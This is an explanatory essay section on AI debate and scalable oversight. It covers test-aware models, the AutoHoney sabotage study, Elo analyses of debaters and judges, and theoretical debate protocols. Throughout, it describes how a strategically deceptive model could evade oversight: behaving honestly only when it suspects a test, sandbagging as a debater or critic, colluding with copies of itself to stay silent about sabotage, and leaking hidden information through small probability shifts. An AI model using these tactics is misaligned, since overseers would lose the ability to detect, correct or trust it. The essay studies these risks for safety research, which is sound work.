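A model that chooses when to lie may choose not to lie in an experiment. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes pre-release tests in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A strategic deceiver with such a suspicion would have good reason to behave. If being caught is nine times as bad for the model as a successful lie is good, then, as in the earlier calculation, it benefits from lying only when it is more than 90% sure of being believed. Assume that the experimenters, who have the answer key, catch every lie told in a test, and that a real overseer catches none. The model should then lie only when it thinks the chance of a test is below 10%. In a sandwiching experiment, it would answer truthfully and explain itself well. The non-experts would do at least as well as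 with a cooperative model, and the experimenters could not tell the two models apart.

An experiment could easily miss lies that a model tells only when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose a model suspects a test on 96% of questions and lies on a fifth of the rest. It would lie on 0.8% of all questions, and there would be a 45% chance that it told no lies in 100 questions.

Assigned dishonesty is less vulnerable to this because a debater told to defend a wrong answer risks nothing by doing so. But a strategic deceiver in that role could concede or argue less well than it can. Judge accuracy would then rise, and developers might trust a protocol that the model could later defeat.

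The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 did any of this. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without concluding that it is one, and a perfectly cooperative model could notice that a scenario looks artificial, as Gemini did with the Secret Service agent. The figure comes from alignment evaluations, which may look much more like tests than a question about a short story does. It also doesn't measure how often the model has the same thought in real use. If that rate were also 96%, the thought would not help the model tell tests from real use.

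To learn whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, experimenters have to compare what it does with and without that suspicion. AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored, 凤凰网科技 reports. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study, placed opportunities for sabotage in four real codebases and gave models goals that conflicted with their task. Models that recognised the test usually schemed less, though some still attempted sabotage. The researchers supplied the conflicting goals through prompts and planted notes, and one was as arbitrary as promoting mechanical pencils. A model pursuing its own goal might be more careful.

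Counting how often a model mentions a test may also miss some cases where the model suspects one. AISI asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only instructed omissions and did not measure how often models leave content out unprompted.

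## Debates between sides of equal and unequal strength

Debate requires an opponent who can expose a lie and who tries to. Experimenters usually provide a capable opponent by having a model argue against a copy of itself. This makes the two sides less equal than they appear, and it doesn't ensure that either will try. A model that suspects a test might hold back, and the judge would see only that one side argued badly.

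### Copies of one model

Irving and colleagues assumed that the two debaters would be about equally strong, because a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. To keep the sides equal, they proposed using the same network for both, and most later experiments with model debaters have done this.

Identical debaters can still have unequal chances because one has to go first. Irving and colleagues saw this in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. One player claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a simple image classifier given only those pixels. Both players used the same search program to choose pixels. With six pixels revealed, the honest player won 88.9% of the time, while the judge was right only 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels.

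In that version, the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. When it could instead win with any wrong digit, the honest player won 81.5% of games if it moved second but only 67.4% if it moved first. Commitment raised these figures to 90.4% and 87.4%, which also made the order matter less. Irving and colleagues suggested other remedies for debates in words. Both sides could speak at the same time, the judge could compare two debates with the order reversed, or one side could start with a handicap, as in Go.

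Irving and colleagues also worried that during training two copies of a model might both learn to be honest and then, with no lies to practise on, lose the ability to expose them. A copy that went back to lying would then win for a while. The two sides would be equally skilled throughout, but neither would be good at exposing lies, which debate relies on.

### Elo ratings for truth and falsehood

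Elo ratings, which come from chess, give a way to measure how equal the sides really are. If the two players' ratings differ by D points, the weaker one should win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a debater rated 200 points below its opponent is expected to win 24% of debates, and one rated 400 points below is expected to win 9%. A model can also have two ratings, one for defending the right answer and one for defending the wrong answer. When it debates a copy of itself, the difference between these ratings determines how often the judge is right. In Khan and colleagues' main results, copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated each other, and the model judge was right 76% of the time and human judges 88%. By the formula, the copy defending the right answer was about 200 points stronger with the model judge and about 350 points stronger with human judges.

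Part of that advantage may come from the truth being easier to defend, which debate is supposed to exploit. But honesty training may also have weakened only the copy that had to lie, for example by making it more likely to concede. Judge accuracy doesn't show how much each effect contributes. If honesty training accounted for 100 of the 200 points, a model that lied as well as it told the truth would reduce the gap to 100 points, and the model judge's accuracy would fall from 76% to 64%. Michael and colleagues' warning against training debaters only from helpful and honest models applies here too.

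The formula also shows what could happen if the liar were the stronger debater. Suppose that defending the truth is worth 200 points, which add to the honest debater's skill rating. A liar rated 200 points above its honest opponent in skill would then win half the time, and one rated 400 points above would win 76% of the time.

Khan and colleagues rated debaters separately on right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended right answers, and the gap grew as debaters became more persuasive overall. This is encouraging because it suggests debate could work better as models improve. However, the gap would also grow if developers' training improved honest argument faster than dishonest argument. Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks and found that stronger debaters made judges only modestly more accurate, so the trend may be weaker outside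 QuALITY.

### Judges weaker than both debaters

Even evenly matched debaters may both be far more capable than their judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's success depends on this gap in capability. They had many language models play four games, each with an overseer and an adversary, and gave every model a separate Elo rating for each role. They then compared these ratings with the models' ratings on the website Chatbot Arena, which they used as a measure of general ability.

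In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a sixth player who is secretly eliminating them. In the code game, the adversary hides a backdoor in a program that must still pass its ordinary tests, and the overseer inspects the program. The war game is a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and another model narrates the outcome. In debate, the judge is the overseer and both debaters count as adversaries.

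| Game | Effect of greater general ability on ratings | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both roles improved, the overseer faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | The judge improved, debaters stayed level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Both roles improved, the adversary faster | 10.0% |
| War game | The overseer improved, the adversary stayed about level | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random in debate is right half the time, so the estimated success rate for debate is less than two percentage points above guessing, although it is much higher than the rates for the other three games. Random play almost never succeeds in those games. Success generally fell as the gap in strength between the sides grew, and in debate it approached 50%.

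Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' ratings to stay level because two opposing debaters should roughly cancel out. They found a similar pattern on QuALITY and on a set of logic questions, but on a fourth set neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability. In the code game, more capable adversaries did better because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked. A working backdoor was no more likely to fool the overseer if a stronger model had written it.

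The success rates in the table are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. A made-up game shows why smaller steps can help. Say that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an adversary of equal general ability. If the adversary is 400 points more capable, the advantage disappears and a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each leave the overseer with a 200-point advantage at both, so the chain succeeds with probability

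0.76 × 0.76 = 58%.

Four steps of 100 points each have an 85% chance of success individually, but only a 52% chance of all succeeding. If the game favours the adversary instead, adding steps lowers the overall success rate from the start.

Engels and colleagues estimated the results of nested oversight from single games, without running a whole chain. Their calculation treats the steps as independent, but a model that escaped detection at one step would be the overseer at the next. They also relied on prompts to make models deceptive, because many of the models they tested were proprietary and they couldn't retrain them.

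Debate can be useful even when the gap in ability is large. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 63% of the logic puzzles by itself and its judge solved only 13%, but a critic made the judge much better at labelling solutions. With gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, which solved 68% and 59% of the programming problems, the critic made almost no difference.

Two of the programming examples show how much the outcome depends on the judge. In the first, a program had to build a tree, a kind of branching network, whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The program treated any total of at least n as possible for a tree with n nodes, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Working alone, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic then pointed out that a tree with three nodes can't have a total of 3, because the minimum is 5. The judge worked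 through that case and rejected the program.

In the second example, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrote a table of checks in which it wrongly credited the program with a special rule for zero, and it dismissed the objection with high confidence. The critic was capable and honest and had found the flaw, so matching the two debaters more evenly would not have corrected the verdict.

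### How much work an honest debater has to do

Much of the theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they take. Irving and colleagues' results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and one of their examples shows how much this assumption matters.

Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. The judge asks her for the count in the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. For numbers up to 200 binary digits long, this takes the judge about 200 rounds of simple arithmetic. But Bob has to know which half is wrong each time, and by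 the best method Irving and colleagues cite, counting the primes would take on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰, which is more than any real debater could do.

Obfuscated arguments remain a problem when the debaters are equally strong. Two debaters with the same limited computing power may both be unable to find the flaw in such an argument, which helps the dishonest debater because only the honest one needs to find it.

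*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires that the honest debater be able to win with not much more work than solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of questions put to human judges must also stay the same however long the solution is.

In simplified form, one debater writes out its reasoning as a series of small steps. The other repeats the work and points to a step that doesn't follow, and the judge checks only that step. If a step depends on human judgement, such as how a reader would understand a clause in a contract, the debaters predict what a person would say, and the judge asks a real person only if that step is disputed. A person might therefore need to read only a few sentences of a long contract. Greater computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater, because the honest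 one can still find the wrong step by redoing the work.

This protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by restricting the kind of reasoning debaters may use. The honest side must be able to reproduce every step, and the steps must be ones that people could check given enough time. In the physics debates, by contrast, nobody could find the false step by repeating a known procedure. The restriction also excludes a model that can recognise a good research idea from experience but can't write down how.

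People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have another version in which each answer has a probability. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe its steps in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. The first debater states the probability that the next step comes out as "yes". Each debater then contributes a random number, and the sum decides the outcome, so neither can control it alone. The second debater may stop the debate and challenge a stated probability, which the judge then tests by collecting repeated answers to that question.

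The number of answers doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning, but it can be very large. It depends on K, a measure of how much the final result can change when the probabilities of individual steps change. For K = 1, the judge checks whether the stated probability is off by at least 1/600, and the formula gives about 20 million answers. Constants in such proofs are often larger than necessary, but measuring a probability near one half that accurately would take hundreds of thousands of answers under any method.

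### Arguments that can survive small errors

Prover–estimator debate, which some of the same researchers proposed in 2025, deals with obfuscated arguments more directly. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate that she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim until a person can settle it.

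Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If one of 1,024 claims is false and nobody knows which, he can give each a probability of 1,023/1,024. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't show that any estimate is badly wrong.

But a dishonest Bob could use the same method against a sound argument. If all 1,024 claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, Bob can put 99.9% on each. Treated as independent, they would then all be true with a probability of only

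0.999^1024 ≈ 36%.

Bob has made the conclusion look unlikely by making each of his estimates only a tenth of a percentage point too low, an error no human judge could notice. The protocol therefore requires Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Irving adds that Alice must know the right answers to the smaller claims. Without this condition, someone could use mathematical tricks to rewrite almost any argument in a form that looks stable but that nobody could evaluate.

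*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further weaknesses of prover–estimator debate. The protocol guarantees honesty only on average, so debaters could still lie on a small share of questions, and a strategic deceiver would want to choose which ones. Also, although Bob has a winning reply to every dishonest strategy, the right reply can depend in complicated ways on what Alice does, so an honest Bob trained against one kind of liar might not be ready for another.

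Their own protocol gives Bob a simpler job. Alice again splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, or he can choose one part at random, using probabilities he works out from the structure of the argument. They then debate that part in the same way.

For example, Alice may argue that most of 99 published papers support some assumption by naming 66 that she says do. If the true number is 49 or fewer, at least 17 of her 66 don't support it. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and will catch her at least about 26% of the time, even if he knows nothing about the papers beforehand. If she names only 50, her majority could depend on a single false one, and a random pick might catch her only 2% of the time. In that case Bob objects that her argument is too sensitive to a single error, and Alice loses. She would lose even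 if exactly 50 papers supported the assumption, so some true claims can't be defended under these rules.

With this protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. But the protocol has to be run many times. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of choosing a false part each time and the argument is three levels deep, he catches a lie in one run out of 64, and needs about 190 runs for a 95% chance of catching it. Checking everything would take far more work, since three levels of 99 parts contain almost a million claims at the bottom. With ten levels, though, Bob would catch the lie in fewer than one run in a million. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

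The more recent protocols require less and less skill from Bob, but Alice still has to know the truth and find a sturdy argument for it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes Bob altogether and describes protocols in which a single model convinces the judge. These protocols need extra assumptions because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, the best-known theorems about checking a single prover fail when the checking relies on human judgement that nobody can write down as a formula.

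Whether obfuscated arguments will be common in practice remains uncertain. Irving thinks the experiments since the original work have been too small or too weak in other ways to detect them, and hopes to see more debates with human participants and datasets designed to produce them.

### When the honest side does not try

Under all these guarantees, a side that follows the honest strategy will probably win whatever the other side does. The guarantees don't cover debates in which neither side follows it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that after training, developers can trust a model's answer without asking a person, as long as the model's opponent doesn't object. A false answer would then be accepted if the opponent chose to keep quiet.

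A critic's silence can be worse than no debate if the judge finds it reassuring. Suppose half of a set of research projects contain sabotage, and a critic normally objects to 60% of the sabotaged projects and 10% of the sound ones. When the critic raises no objection, the judge can reasonably put the chance of sabotage at 31%. But if the critic has decided never to object to sabotage, the true chance is 53%. Testing the critic beforehand on planted flaws might not reveal this, because the critic could report those flaws and stay silent only about the work of its own copies.

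Debate makes one side's win the other's loss, which is meant to keep the two sides from cooperating. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but nobody can define honesty well enough to reward it directly, and two debaters with a shared reward could agree on a consistent set of lies. They also suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which should make deliberate lies easy to discover, but this helps only if the debater that discovers a lie has an incentive to report it.

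A debater rewarded for winning has no reason to keep quiet about a flaw unless it has a goal beyond the debate, as a strategic deceiver does. Using copies of one model is then a weakness, because they are likely to share its aims as well as its abilities. If the model aims to get flawed research approved, the copy assigned to criticise that research probably has the same aim. A different model is less likely to share it, but the developer has to find one that is equally capable, and an older model that developers trust more may be too weak to find the flaw. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their debates assume both sides really compete, and that advanced models might work together to deceive the judge.

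In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) tested debate on the honest and altered research projects in Auditing Sabotage Bench. Debate gave little or no benefit over a judge working alone. Assigning many agents to each investigate one specific way the code might have been sabotaged raised AUROC by about 0.09, though this could be chance. They are also studying how debate performs when an untrusted debater actively sabotages it. If a critic adds so little when it tries, the judge loses little when it merely holds back. A critic that directed attention to harmless oddities could do more damage, because the honest projects contain many of them.

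A debater might argue honestly and win while still serving an aim of its own. Holland and colleagues show how this could happen in the version of debate where debaters state probabilities. Because the judge tolerates small errors, a debater can shift its stated probabilities slightly up or down without losing. The pattern of these shifts can reveal information about something the judge never asked about. Each round reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the verdict remains correct. In a debate in ordinary language, a debater could do the equivalent by choosing, from several true arguments that would all win, the one that also gives the judge an impression of something else that is useful to the debater. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that lean the same way over many rounds. This limits the particular strategy they studied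 but gives the judge more work.

How much these problems matter depends partly on how hard it is to give a very capable model good aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, debated this with Irving at a conference in August 2026. In *Transcript*, which gustaf (2026) prepared from the recording, Yudkowsky says he expects that current human institutions, or any that closely resemble them, will be unable to align superhuman AI. Irving signalled by hand that he strongly disagreed.

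The theory of debate gives some support to Irving's optimism, because it shows that a judge can learn the truth from far more capable debaters if one of them argues honestly and the problem has the right structure. It does much less to answer Yudkowsky's pessimism, because training still has to produce a debater that argues honestly when it could gain more by cooperating with its opponent.
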